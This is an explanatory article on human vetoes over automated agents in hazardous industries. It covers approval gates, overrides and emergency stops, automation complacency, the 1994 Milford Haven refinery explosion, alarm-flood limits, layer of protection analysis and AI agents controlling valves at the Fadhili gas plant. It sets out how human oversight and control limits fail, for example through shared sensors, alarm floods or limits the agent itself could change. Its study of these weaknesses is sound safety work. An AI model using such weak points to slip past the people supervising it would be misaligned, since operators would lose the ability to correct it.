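# Human veto and oversight of automated agents in safety-critical industries

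## What a human veto over an automated agent is, and what it needs to work

A human veto over an automated agent is a person's power to prevent, stop or reverse what the agent does. An automated agent here means any system that chooses and carries out actions itself, from a flight-control function in an airliner to an AI model that uses software tools. Chemical plants, airlines and developers of self-driving cars rely on such vetoes because a wrong action can release poison or kill people, and in some places the law requires one. Whether the person can use that power in time depends on how engineers build the veto and on the person's state when it is needed.

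Suppose an operator in the control room of a gas plant watches an AI agent run a unit that holds toxic gas. All day the agent makes small adjustments to the unit's valves, sending its commands through the distributed control system, the computers that run the plant's ordinary operation. Then the agent begins to close an outlet valve that should stay open, and the pressure in the vessel rises. A veto point is any place in this sequence where the operator can prevent, reverse or halt the agent's action.

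### Four kinds of veto, and the time each one takes

The plant's designers could use an approval gate, which keeps the valve where it is until the operator agrees to the agent's proposed change. They could let the agent act and give the operator an override, a command that replaces the agent's command while the unit keeps running. They could fit an emergency stop, which takes the unit to a safe condition regardless of the agent's commands. Or they could rely on reversal, where the agent acts and someone who later finds a mistake puts the valve back.

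An approval gate takes time on every action, good or bad. If the agent proposes one action a minute and the operator needs twenty seconds to check it, checking takes up a third of the shift. An override takes no extra time while things go well, but once they go badly the operator has to act before the process gets worse. Pressing an emergency stop takes a second, but the plant then has to start the unit up again. Reversal can wait for the morning review if someone can still undo the damage by then, which is possible with a wrongly closed valve but not with escaped gas.

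Designers of software agents already sort actions by whether they can be reversed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends requiring approval for every irreversible action, such as deleting files or sending emails, and generally not for reversible ones, such as reading files. It also recommends more scrutiny for new actions and those that affect other people. The rule is harder to apply to a valve, because the valve can be moved back but the consequences of moving it are reversible only for a while.

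Process engineers use the term "process safety time" for the time from the moment something goes wrong to the moment the process becomes unsafe. PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025) describes a process that first drifts to a level that sets off an alarm, then to a level that triggers a trip (an automatic shutdown), and finally to the unsafe state. The safety instrumented system, a separate set of sensors, logic and valves, carries out the trip. An operator who wants to correct the agent and keep the unit running has only the time between the alarm and the trip.

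In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on process plants with examples from the cockpit, Bainbridge (1983) argued that the right response to a failure depends on how fast it unfolds. Operators can shut a process down by hand if they can leave it alone for several minutes while they work out what is happening. For failures that unfold within a few seconds, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever the investment. If engineers could not supply one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, they should not build the process. Good judgement takes longer than either response, and operators who ran plants by hand would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing.

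The terms "human in the loop" and "human on the loop" cause a lot of confusion. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes them by causation. A person is in the loop if the system cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution, and on the loop if the system produces decisions by default and the person can prevent or change them. The paper calls the first arrangement a gate and the second a switch. A widely used scale of automation places the two at adjacent levels. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the human objects within a limited time.

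The difference between levels 5 and 6 matters most when the operator does nothing. If the operator has dozed off, a level 5 agent leaves the valve alone because it needs approval, while a level 6 agent moves it because nobody has vetoed the action. Requiring approval is often safer, but it protects people only where leaving things as they are is safe. If the agent is asking permission to relieve pressure that is already climbing, the pressure keeps rising if nobody answers.

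One person can hold several of these positions at once. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency faster than any driver could intervene. The driver can influence the braking only by adjusting its sensitivity beforehand. Periodic review of logs has a similar limit. It changes what the system does later, but it amounts to a veto only over actions that have not yet taken effect or that someone can still reverse.

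### Why stopping can be dangerous

An emergency stop requires a safe state, meaning a condition in which the system can remain without causing harm. For a factory robot, that is usually standstill. An aircraft cannot safely stop in the air, and Bainbridge used it as the example of a system that someone or something has to stabilise because nobody can shut it down. A pilot who cuts off a faulty automatic function in flight still has to fly the aircraft.

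An operator can stop the pumps on a chemical unit, but the material inside may go on reacting. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Investigations of Incidents during Startups and Shutdowns* describes a distillation column at First Chemical Corporation in Pascagoula, Mississippi, that exploded in October 2002, five weeks after the plant shut it down. The column still held 1,200 gallons of mononitrotoluene, a raw material for dyes and rubber chemicals. Staff thought the column was isolated, but steam leaking through manual valves kept heating the mononitrotoluene until it decomposed and the reaction ran away. The explosion injured three workers.

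In March 2001, workers at a BP Amoco plant in Augusta, Georgia, had mechanical trouble while starting a production unit and diverted an unusually large amount of partly reacted plastic into a catch tank built for that purpose. The plastic kept decomposing in the tank, foamed into the connecting pipes, hardened and plugged the vent line. When workers tried to open the tank about twelve hours later, the cover blew off and the hot plastic killed three of them.

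The Board also cites an industry body's estimate, based on loss data from 1992, that process safety incidents occur five times more often during startup than during normal operation. It also cites a 2010 study of refineries, which found that half of all such incidents occurred during startups, shutdowns and other infrequent events. These figures are old and combine planned stops with emergency ones, so they don't measure how dangerous it is to press the stop button. They do show that pressing it carries some risk, because most stops lead to a restart. Stopping one unit can also disturb neighbouring units. On one refinery project that PTQ covered, engineers worried that a loss of steam would set off a cascade of safety shutdowns.

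One reason to keep a person in the process is that a human can diagnose a false alarm and prevent a needless shutdown, as the consultancy Process Improvement Institute (2026) points out. Automatic trips are quick, but one triggered by a broken sensor will shut down a healthy unit.

### Four things that have to go right

Stopping the agent's bad move takes four steps. The control room operator has to notice that something is wrong. The operator then has to judge that the agent is at fault, ruling out a broken gauge or a sensible manoeuvre that looks odd. Next, the operator has to act before the process becomes unsafe. Finally, the command has to take effect, so that the valve actually opens.

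Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they have causal power (the means to make a difference), epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation), self-control (the ability to choose a course of action and follow it through) and fitting intentions (a wish to reduce the risk).

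The two lists overlap but do not match item by item. Noticing and judging both fall under epistemic access. Whether the command takes effect falls under causal power, where Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options" such as a stop button that does not work, or a workplace that by default ignores what the overseer does. No separate condition covers acting in time. Time pressure first reduces the overseer's knowledge and, in extreme cases, their causal power too, since a person may not reach the button if the chance to override lasts a split second.

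Self-control and intentions bear on every step. Sterz and colleagues mention sleep deprivation and jobs so dull that a normal person's mind cannot help wandering. An overseer who has to file a report after each override may let a doubtful action pass to avoid having to justify the objection. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) saw how tedious oversight can get in four workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, where participants had 20 minutes to check 82 AI-graded test answers, less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Grading exams is very different from running a gas plant, but control room operators can also have more to check than time allows.

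Sterz and colleagues hold that causal power, knowledge and self-control together make a person morally responsible for the outcome. If they are right, an operator whose stop button did not work, or who could not have known what the system was doing, was not responsible for failing to stop it, even if the job description included doing so.

The four steps form a chain, so their chances multiply. With invented but respectable-looking numbers:

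P(fault stopped) = P(notices) × P(judges correctly, having noticed) × P(acts in time, having judged correctly) × P(command works, having acted in time)

= 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.62

No step here looks alarming, and yet 38% of faults get through.

Each chance in that formula applies only to the cases that passed the earlier steps. The 0.8 is the chance that an operator judges a fault correctly after noticing it, under the conditions in which they noticed it. Noticing a fault late still counts as noticing it, but leaves less time, so the chance of acting in time falls. A plant therefore cannot measure each step in a separate test and multiply the results. Trainees who diagnose 95% of the faults an instructor points out may do much worse with a fault they notice themselves during a busy night.

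Perfect judgement would raise the share of faults stopped from 62% to 77%, while a perfect command path would raise it only to about 65%. To stop 90% of faults, four equally reliable steps would each have to succeed more than 97% of the time. Plants often assume a 90% chance of success when they count an operator's response to an alarm as an independent protection layer, a safeguard that can stop an accident by itself. Logerot, in *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?* (2022), questioned whether plants do enough to justify that figure. The instrument has to be in good order, the alarm must not have been disabled or suppressed, and the operator has to know what to do and do it. Sometimes the response takes two operators.

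The formula leaves out the error of vetoing a correct action. Sterz and colleagues cite evidence that people who trust a system too little, or themselves too much, override accurate outputs. Where stopping is hazardous, such a veto can cause the kind of accident it was meant to prevent.

### Why attention and skill fade

To judge an agent's action, a person needs situation awareness, which means knowing what the system is doing, why, and what it will do next. Automation complacency and automation bias both undermine it. Complacency is checking an automated system less than its possible failures call for, usually because it has been reliable. A complacent operator in the gas plant does not look at the pressure gauge. Automation bias is following an automated recommendation, or treating the lack of a warning as a sign that all is well, despite available evidence to the contrary. An operator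 with this bias sees the pressure rising and goes along with the agent anyway.

Operators can fall into either lapse without being lazy. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the empirical studies, links complacency to situations in which manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. Laboratory experiments since 1993 have measured the size of this effect. Sterz and colleagues even call it rational to turn to other work when a system performs well. But months without a bad consequence can turn this into a habit, which the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey named "learned carelessness".

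Companies may be planning to rely on that good record. In the interviews for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), nearly everyone described human in the loop as the current default, and many expected a move to human on the loop. One interviewee supported keeping people in the loop in the energy industry, and expected to "incrementally release the human" as confidence in the system grew. A record of reliability is a sensible reason to relax control, but it also weakens the remaining human check, because an operator who is expected to catch a rare failure has had less and less reason to look for one.

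Bainbridge also argues that operators can lose the skills they need to take over. A designer who regards the operator as unreliable automates whatever can be automated, leaving the operator to watch the system and take over when it fails. But physical skills fade without use. Experienced operators bring a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while inexperienced ones overshoot and make it swing around the target. After a long period of watching, an experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one. If the process then swings, it is hard to tell whether the plant is faulty or the operator has misjudged the correction.

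Knowledge also fades, because people recall best what they use often. The person takes over when something has already gone wrong and the process needs unusual handling, so they need more skill than average, but automation has removed the routine work that would have maintained it. Bainbridge added that the first generation of automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later operators would not have.

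A human veto needs more than a person watching the automation. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The automation can also hide a growing fault by correcting for it until the fault is beyond the automation's control.

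All this concerned the automation of 1983, and the paper argues from other people's studies, with no experiment of its own. Later work mostly agrees. Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects*, reviewed 52 papers from the journal *Human Factors* and found that the recurring effects included skill decay and slower takeovers when people were multitasking. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend the argument to AI agents, which produce more intermediate steps than a person can read and ask for approval so often that users stop paying attention. Their evidence comes largely from writing, coding and similar office work, and they present some of it as early. It supports the general mechanism better than it supports any estimate of how fast a plant operator would lose skill.

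Bainbridge suggested that operators run the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator where that is impossible. Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has anticipated, so Bainbridge wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. Operators get plenty of practice on the job in a plant with frequent alarms, so the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the most spending on training.

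## The 1994 Milford Haven refinery explosion: operators as a layer of protection

On 24 July 1994 an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, injured 26 people, none of them seriously. The control room operators had been struggling with a disturbance for about five hours, during which they could have shut the unit down. The refinery ran on conventional automation, in which control loops open and close valves to hold levels, flows and pressures at the values operators choose. It had nothing like an AI agent, but its operators, like anyone supervising one, had to work out from a screen whether the equipment was really doing what the screen showed.

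### Five hours of disturbance

A thunderstorm crossed the refinery that morning. Lightning started a fire in the crude distillation unit, which feeds the rest of the site, and the storm disrupted several other units. Staff shut down most of the affected units but kept running the fluid catalytic cracking unit, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products such as petrol.

During the upset, the outlet valve closed on the unit's debutaniser, a column that separates butane from petrol. The valve should have reopened when liquid started flowing into the column again. The control system indicated that it had, but the valve was still shut. Liquid kept entering the column and could not leave by the normal route. Once the column was full, liquid escaped through the pressure relief system into the flare line, which carries unwanted gas away to be burned.

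A drum in the flare line catches stray liquid. The refinery had changed the drum's pumping system, and the pumps could no longer empty it fast enough. Liquid overflowed into an outlet pipe, which broke under the load. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped, drifted as a cloud and exploded at 13:23.

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), investigated the explosion. Its report, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, lists failings that include poor maintenance of the plant and its instruments, and a plant modification whose possible consequences nobody had assessed. HSE also criticised the control room graphics, which gave no overview of the process, and the excessive number of alarms.

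The investigators counted 275 alarms in the last eleven minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds, for two operators. Engineers call this an alarm flood: more alarms in a short time than an operator can read and act on. The control system had 2,040 alarms in all, and 87% of them carried a high priority, so the priority label was little help in choosing which to read first. (An experiment in a simulated formaldehyde plant has since tested how much alarm prioritisation helps.)

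### Where the veto failed

A veto works only if someone notices the fault, judges it correctly and acts in time, and the command then takes effect. At Milford Haven the operators noticed early that the plant was in trouble, since half the site was shutting down, but they did not work out that the debutaniser was filling up. The display wrongly showed the valve as open, and they had no overview for comparing the liquid going into the column with the liquid coming out. A mismatch would have exposed the stuck valve.

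The command path had also failed, and the valve did not open when signalled. That failure alone need not have caused an explosion, because the operators could still have stopped the feed without the outlet valve. HSE criticised the attempts to keep the unit running when staff should have shut it down.

This criticism is fair, though easier to make in hindsight. Shutdowns and restarts also carry risks, and an operator who believes the valve is open has reason to expect the unit to settle. HSE also found that the operators had no training for a long and stressful upset. For most of the five hours, they had time to act but misunderstood the state of the plant. By the final eleven minutes, they had so many alarms that acting in time had also become difficult.

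HSE recommended that the ultimate safety of a plant should not depend on an operator's response to a control system alarm. In practice, plants do rely on such responses, and process engineers have a method for deciding how much reliance is acceptable.

### Counting a person as a safeguard

In layer of protection analysis, an engineer picks one accident, such as a tank overflowing, and estimates the frequency of an event that could start it. The engineer then lists the independent protection layers and gives each a probability of failure on demand, the chance that the layer does not work when needed. Multiplying the event's frequency by these probabilities gives the expected frequency of the accident.

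Suppose a dangerous upset occurs once every ten years. An operator who should respond to an alarm fails one time in ten, and the safety instrumented system fails one time in a hundred:

Accident frequency = 0.1 per year × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per year

That is one accident in 10,000 years, or about one per century across a hundred identical plants.

Plants often assume that an operator will respond successfully to an alarm 90% of the time, which is usually the most they may claim. Engineers express this limit as a risk reduction factor of ten, because the operator fails to stop a tenth of the upsets. The limit applies if the alarm comes through the ordinary control system, however good the individual operator's record. It comes from IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries, and its British version, BS EN 61511. *Safety and environmental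 standards for fuel storage sites* (2009) explains how to apply it. That report is by the Process Safety Leadership Group, which British regulators, companies and unions formed after the Buncefield fuel depot explosion of 2005.

The limit covers the whole chain from sensor to valve. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* divides the alarm layer into a sensor, an annunciator (the device that sounds or displays the alarm), an operator and a "final element" such as a valve or pump. An extra level gauge with its own alarm is therefore not a protection layer on its own, because someone must also know how to respond to the alarm and have working equipment to do so.

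Equipment failures can account for much of the 10% of demands on which an alarm layer is allowed to fail. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* (2013) gives example calculations in which hardware alone fails on 4.5% of demands with an ordinary control system and 2.4% with safety-rated equipment. For the whole layer to work 90% of the time, the operator has to succeed about 94% of the time with the ordinary hardware (0.90 ÷ 0.955) and about 92% with the safety-rated hardware.

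A company can claim a risk reduction of more than a factor of ten only if the whole alarm function, including the operator, meets the standard's requirements for a safety instrumented function. A specialist then has to estimate how likely the operator is to make an error in observing, diagnosing, planning or acting. Even so, the Leadership Group supports a rule that no function relying on an operator should count as safety integrity level 2, which requires a function to fail less than one time in a hundred.

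The factor of ten is a maximum, and a plant still has to justify claiming it. Britain's Health and Safety Laboratory (HSL, 2016) complained in a presentation that IEC 61511 mentions human factors but gives little or no help in including them in the analysis. Some companies avoid the problem by giving operators no credit. Process Improvement Institute thinks this goes too far, since instruments also fail. It sets out five steps for qualifying a human response as a layer of protection, starting with identifying which limits should prompt a response.

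### When the safeguard shares a part with the fault

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the layers fail independently. Suppose the level controller and the operator's alarm both read the same sensor. The sensor sticks at a low reading, the controller lets the vessel fill, and the alarm stays silent because the level looks normal. The operator cannot respond to an alarm that never sounds, so the credit disappears:

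Accident frequency = 0.1 per year × 0.01 = 0.001 per year

The expected accident rate is now one in 1,000 years, ten times the previous rate, although nobody has changed the equipment or the operator. Returning to one in 10,000 years without counting on the operator would require a safety instrumented system that fails only one time in 1,000. If that system also relied on the stuck sensor, no layer in the calculation would keep the upset from becoming an accident, and the expected rate would be one accident every ten years.

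Not every upset begins with the sensor, of course. If half of them do, the operator still deserves credit for the other half:

Accident frequency = (0.05 × 0.1 × 0.01) + (0.05 × 0.01) = 0.00055 per year

This comes to about one accident every 1,800 years. The shared sensor causes roughly ten times as many accidents as everything else combined, so a second sensor would help far more than better training. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* allows this kind of breakdown if the analyst can support it, but giving the alarm no credit is simpler and more cautious.

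The same rule applies to valves. If an upset begins because a valve will not move, the operator's response cannot depend on moving that valve. An analyst assessing Milford Haven would therefore give no credit for a plan to open the debutaniser outlet. A plan to stop the feed with a different valve could earn credit if the operators had an independent signal to do so.

People can also be the shared part. The analysis includes operator errors as causes of accidents, and *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* gives the example of a weekly task with an error probability of 0.01, which produces 0.52 errors a year, or about one every two years. If an operator's mistake started the upset, the cautious approach is to assume that the same person will also get the alarm response wrong. Claiming otherwise requires a detailed analysis of how the operator would discover the mistake.

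A second person does not always fix this either. According to the Leadership Group, checking often reduces risk less than people expect, because colleagues are reluctant to check each other or assume that an experienced operator has done the job properly. If the first operator tells the checker which valve to look at, the checker may confirm that it is closed and miss that it is the wrong valve. The first operator may also take less care, knowing that a check will follow. The group wants analysts to explain why the checker would spot an error that the first person missed, and to claim no risk reduction from the check if they cannot. It is worth asking for the same explanation with AI controllers, such as the agents at the Fadhili gas plant, if the people supervising them see only the data that the agents use.

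The standard is just as strict about the ordinary control system. An analyst may not assume that it fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about once in eleven years, unless the company designs and manages the whole system to the safety standard. The example's rate of one upset every ten years is therefore close to the lowest that a plant may claim for ordinary automation, even if its controllers have run for decades without trouble.

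### Whether there is time to respond

Even with a good alarm and an independent valve, an operator needs enough time to notice the alarm, diagnose the problem, plan a response and carry it out before the process passes the point of no return. Closing a remotely operated valve may take seconds, but some responses involve radioing a colleague to walk across the site and turn a valve by hand.

Engineers tend to underestimate how hard it is to diagnose a fault, because they know which fault they are analysing and the right response looks obvious. The Leadership Group tells them to consider new staff, as well as experienced operators who have never seen the alarm, who may be common on a well-run site where few things go wrong. If the operator would have to ask a supervisor what to do, the group advises caution before giving the response any credit.

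Nuclear regulators have turned this into a formal test. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance for reviewing manual actions that a safety analysis relies on (NRC, 2016) requires the time available to exceed the time required by an adequate margin. The time available comes from an analysis of how the plant behaves after the fault. To estimate the time required, the applicant breaks the job into parts, such as acknowledging an alarm, finding the procedure and starting a pump, and estimates how long each takes. The estimate includes time for diagnosis, communication and walking.

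One acceptable margin is the longest time operators would need to recover from any single plausible mistake. Suppose operators have 40 minutes to complete an action that takes 15, and the longest recovery would take 10. The action passes because they need only 25 of the 40 minutes. But the NRC looks more closely when the time available exceeds the time required for the action by less than about 30 minutes, and here the difference is 25. The applicant should then confirm the estimate by at least two methods, because a small error could eliminate the margin.

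Real crews then perform the action on a simulator of the plant. Their average time must not exceed the estimate, and every crew's time plus the margin must be shorter than the time available. With the numbers above, four crews that took 8, 9, 9 and 31 minutes would average just over 14 minutes and meet the 15-minute estimate. The slowest crew would still fail, because 31 minutes plus the 10-minute margin is 41 minutes, which exceeds the time available. The plant can change the design or the procedure and try again. If it cannot find a manual response that works, the NRC advises it to consider automating the action.

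An older NRC notice, from 1997, describes one such action. At one reactor unit, operators had to complete more than ten manual steps to switch the emergency cooling system to a new water supply after an alarm warned that the storage tank was running low. The designers set the alarm at a level that would leave enough time for these steps. Raising an alarm level is an easy way to give operators more time, but an alarm set too close to normal operation will go off when nothing is wrong.

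Later changes to equipment, procedures or training can slow down operators who once passed the test, so NRC expects plants to keep monitoring whether operators can still perform the action. It also exempts no action from evaluation just because operators have a long time to perform it. Milford Haven supports that choice, because the time operators need to diagnose a fault has no clear upper limit when the display is wrong, and even five hours can be too short. The NRC test partly addresses this by letting the analysis rely only on alarms, controls and displays that would still work during the event.

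### Limits on the number of alarms

The timing test considers one action at a time, while operators in a real upset face many alarms at once. The best-known guide to alarm systems is EEMUA 191, from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association. EEMUA first published it in 1999, five years after the explosion, and says that users of alarm systems developed it with input from HSE. Two formal standards, the American ISA-18.2 and the international IEC 62682, align with it. The fourth edition, covered on its release in Plant & Works Engineering's *Good practice for all aspects of industrial alarm systems* (2024), updates the terminology and adds material on remote sites.

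An article hosted by the control system manufacturer Emerson gives a typical set of alarm targets, many copied directly from EEMUA 191. The action limit is the point at which the plant should do something about its alarms.

| Measure | Target | Action limit |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per operator per hour | under 12 | over 18 |
| Average alarms per operator per day | under 288 | over 432 |
| Share of 10-minute periods with more than 10 alarms | under 1% | over 5% |
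| Most alarms in any 10-minute period | 10 or fewer | more than 10 |
| Share of time in alarm flood | under 1% | over 5% |

An operator who receives twelve alarms an hour has five minutes for each. At Milford Haven, 250 alarms arrived every ten minutes. Even if the two operators had divided them evenly, each would have had 125 in ten minutes, more than twelve times the maximum of ten.

Average alarm rates, however, would not have revealed the problem. A single operator could receive all 275 of those alarms in eleven minutes, then 12 more over the rest of the day, and the total would still be under the daily target of 288. The plant could also meet the target for time in flood, because eleven minutes is about 0.8% of a day. Of the measures in the table, only the limit on the worst ten minutes reliably exposes a short, severe flood. A plant's average alarm rate alone therefore reveals very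 little about whether its operators could use their veto in an emergency.

Chemical Engineering's *Facts at your Fingertips* says operators can handle ten alarms in ten minutes only for short periods and only if the alarms are simple. It also says thousands of alarms per day are common in the chemical industry, so many plants have been far above the targets. A longer Chemical Engineering article on alarm performance calls the targets a reasonable starting point but says they need to be validated by more research on operators. It advises plants to survey their own staff and study their own alarm floods.

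The rate can also be difficult to measure. In a university dissertation, Hills compared two companies' alarm records with the three standards and found that rapidly repeating alarms distort the performance figures. One faulty sensor that triggers hundreds of alarms can make a whole system look worse than it is, or hide an improvement elsewhere.

The ISA-18.2 standard changed how plants decide which alarms to have. ISA's *From managing to optimizing alarms* describes the older approach as starting with a large number of alarms and cutting it down. The standard instead sets out a life cycle. A company first writes down its principles for alarms, then identifies possible alarms and checks that each one is justified before adding it to the design. An alarm must signal something that needs a timely response from the operator, which rules out the many messages that only report a change. After installation,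 the company monitors the alarms, controls changes to them and audits the results.

Investigators could also hold companies to ISA-18.2, which counts as "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practice". ISA lists the Occupational Safety and Health Administration and the Chemical Safety Board among the US bodies that use the standard as a benchmark. A company that floods its operators with alarms now has to explain why it departed from accepted practice.

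Fewer alarms do not guarantee an attentive operator. In its staffing guidance, the NRC says operators perform best when their workload is neither too high nor too low. The alarm targets in the table set only an upper limit, so a shift with no alarms would meet all of them.

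## The Fadhili gas plant: AI agents that control a hazardous process

In October 2025 the Japanese automation company Yokogawa and the oil company Aramco announced that several AI agents were directly controlling a hazardous unit at the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The unit performs acid gas removal, which takes carbon dioxide and hydrogen sulphide, a gas that can kill within minutes, out of natural gas. At Milford Haven the operators chose the target values and the controllers held them. The Fadhili agents adjust the process without prior human approval, so the operators are on the loop rather than in it.

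Yokogawa (2025) reported that the unit used 10 to 15% less steam and amine (the chemical that absorbs the two gases) and about 5% less power. The process was also more stable, and operators intervened by hand much less often. These are the companies' own early figures from an unfinished evaluation. The announcement does not give the number of interventions before and after, or the periods the companies compared. Karthik Gopalakrishnan, a Yokogawa consultant, still called the project a proof of concept in Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025).

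### How the agents learn

The agents use reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score. In process control, the agent is the controller, the environment is the plant, and the goal is to find the best policy, a rule that picks an action for each state of the plant (Spielberg, 2019). In each trial, the agent reads the sensors, moves a valve and receives a score for the result. Over many trials, it shifts towards the actions that lead to the highest total score.

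Designers express their priorities through the score. Suppose they deduct one point for each percentage point by which a liquid level misses its target, and one for each tonne of steam used. An action that misses by 1% and uses three tonnes scores −4. An action that misses by 2% and uses one tonne scores −3, so the agent learns to accept the larger miss to save steam. If they deducted three points for each percentage point instead, the scores would be −6 and −7, and the agent would keep the level closer to its target. Takamitsu Matsubara of the Nara Institute of Science and Technology, which developed the method with Yokogawa, calls the design of this reward function the key to reinforcement learning.

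The method's full name is Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), and it grew out of an algorithm for training robots. *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process* (2020) explains the parts of a closely related method:

- The factorial part splits up the choice of action. Five valves with five possible moves each give 3,125 combinations, but only 25 moves if the agent can evaluate each valve separately.
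- The kernel part lets the agent estimate the value of a new state from similar states, so it does not have to visit every one.
- Dynamic policy programming keeps learning stable when there are few trials. It does this by limiting how much the policy changes at each step.

Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues (2025), who work for Yokogawa and its subsidiary KBC, report in *Smart control, real impact* that FKDPP learned to control complex processes such as distillation in about 30 trials in simulations. Conventional reinforcement learning needs far more trials, and every trial on a real plant carries risk and cost.

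Gopalakrishnan says the agents also receive a growing penalty as they move away from the desired outcome, and that engineers set boundaries the agents must not cross. But a penalty in training only makes a bad action less likely. An agent in a situation unlike any in its training may still choose that action, and then something outside the agent has to stop it. Yokogawa claims only that its AI can handle unfamiliar situations "to a certain extent". That qualification is missing from two trade articles about Fadhili, Automation World's *Yokogawa Implements Multiple AI Agents at Gas Plant for Autonomous Control* and Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant*.

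### From the simulator to live valves

Yokogawa trained the Fadhili agents on a simulator of the plant, evaluated their reliability, and then connected them to CENTUM VP, its distributed control system. The companies introduced them in three phases, section by section, until the agents controlled the core of the unit. According to Automation World, the agents took over areas that had been hard to automate and had needed manual operation.

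Much more is public about an earlier run at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, then owned by JSR and now by ENEOS Materials. A distillation column there separates butadiene, a flammable raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. Weather changes kept disturbing the column. Conventional automation could not manage two of its valves, so operators moved them by hand. Gopalakrishnan recalls that they had to make an adjustment every 10 to 15 minutes.

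The project began with training on a simulator. In the next stage, which worked as an approval gate, the AI proposed valve positions and operators typed them into the control system. The team also checked the AI against past and live data, and asked whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. The AI moved the valves itself only after these checks. The operators had approved its general behaviour in advance and no longer approved each move.

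The AI controlled the column without a break for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Yokogawa (2022) reported that "only monitoring was needed", but the operators were nervous. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff remembers several phone calls from operators asking whether it was OK to stop the AI. The AI was operating the valves in ways they had not thought of.

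These calls are the best evidence from either plant on how people use the veto. The operators noticed something odd but could not tell whether it was a fault or a clever move, and they seem to have doubted their authority to stop it. In Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Yokogawa vice president Kenji Hasegawa wrote that the project would count as a success only if the AI had full control for at least 30 days. Stopping it on day 20 might have spoiled the test, which gave operators another reason to hesitate. A plant that wants a fast veto should tell operators to stop the agent first and phone afterwards.

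ENEOS Materials formally adopted the AI in March 2023, after almost a year of operation. Yokogawa (2023) reported that the AI had run without problems even as outside temperatures varied by about 40°C. It also reported a 40% cut in the steam used to maintain the liquid level, so the saving for the whole plant was smaller. Yokogawa said that the same AI model could remain in use after modifications to the plant. However, it later said that a new, more stable version had taken over in April 2022, so most of the year's record comes from a revised model.

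Good results in ordinary operation are weak evidence of how an agent will handle a rare fault. Donepudi and colleagues describe building the simulator from two years of plant data, and a well-run plant may go two years without a serious upset. Bainbridge's warning about simulators and unanticipated faults applies as much to an agent trained on a simulator as to human trainees.

### The path from agent to valve

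In the installation that Donepudi and colleagues describe, the agent runs on a separate computer called the Control AI Station. The distributed control system collects sensor readings and sends them to this computer through OPC, a standard for exchanging data between industrial systems. The agent calculates an action and returns it by the same route, and the control system sends the command to the valve. Engineers can therefore set limits on the agent's actions in the control system, as long as they do not give the agent permission to change those limits.

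Acid gas removal shows why those limits matter. Natural gas enters a high-pressure vessel, where a falling stream of amine solution absorbs the hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide. The amine collects at the bottom and flows through a valve into equipment at much lower pressure. Steam later drives the gases off so the plant can reuse the amine. If the valve opens too far, the amine drains out and high-pressure gas follows it into the low-pressure equipment, which may burst. Yokogawa and Aramco have not said which valves the agents move at Fadhili, so the following sequence is only an illustration.

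Suppose the agent commands the valve to open to 80%, but engineers have limited its commands to between 30% and 50%. The control system opens the valve to 50%. If 50% is still too far, the level keeps falling and an alarm sounds. The operator can switch the valve from the agent to manual control, but this normally leaves the valve where it is, so the operator still has to close it. If nobody does, the safety instrumented system detects the low level with its own sensor and closes a separate shutoff valve. The agent cannot reopen that valve because it has no connection to it.

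Some of this comes from the companies' publications and some is general engineering practice:

| Way to stop the agent | What the companies have published | General practice |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on commands | Training includes boundaries and penalties. The Yokkaichi model works within 5% of the target level. | The control system restricts each command and how fast it can change. |
| Return to manual control | Yokkaichi staff can stop the AI and go back to normal control. The Fadhili announcement does not describe an override. | The operator takes over the valve, which stays in its last position. |
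| Interlocks in the control system | Yokkaichi used its existing interlocks. Fadhili uses the existing plant's safety functions. | The control system blocks an action unless certain conditions hold. |
| Safety instrumented system | CENTUM VP can operate together with one. Yokkaichi staff mention safety instrumentation. | Separate sensors, logic and valves shut the process down. |

Operators at Fadhili can presumably still override the agents, since the announcement reports fewer manual interventions rather than none. It does not explain how they do so, how long an override takes or whether they need permission. Engineer Live reports that the plant's safety and interlock functions remained fully intact, but names no source.

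The shutdown system also has to be independent of the agent. If both rely on the same level sensor and it sticks at a high reading, the agent opens the valve and the shutdown system never trips.

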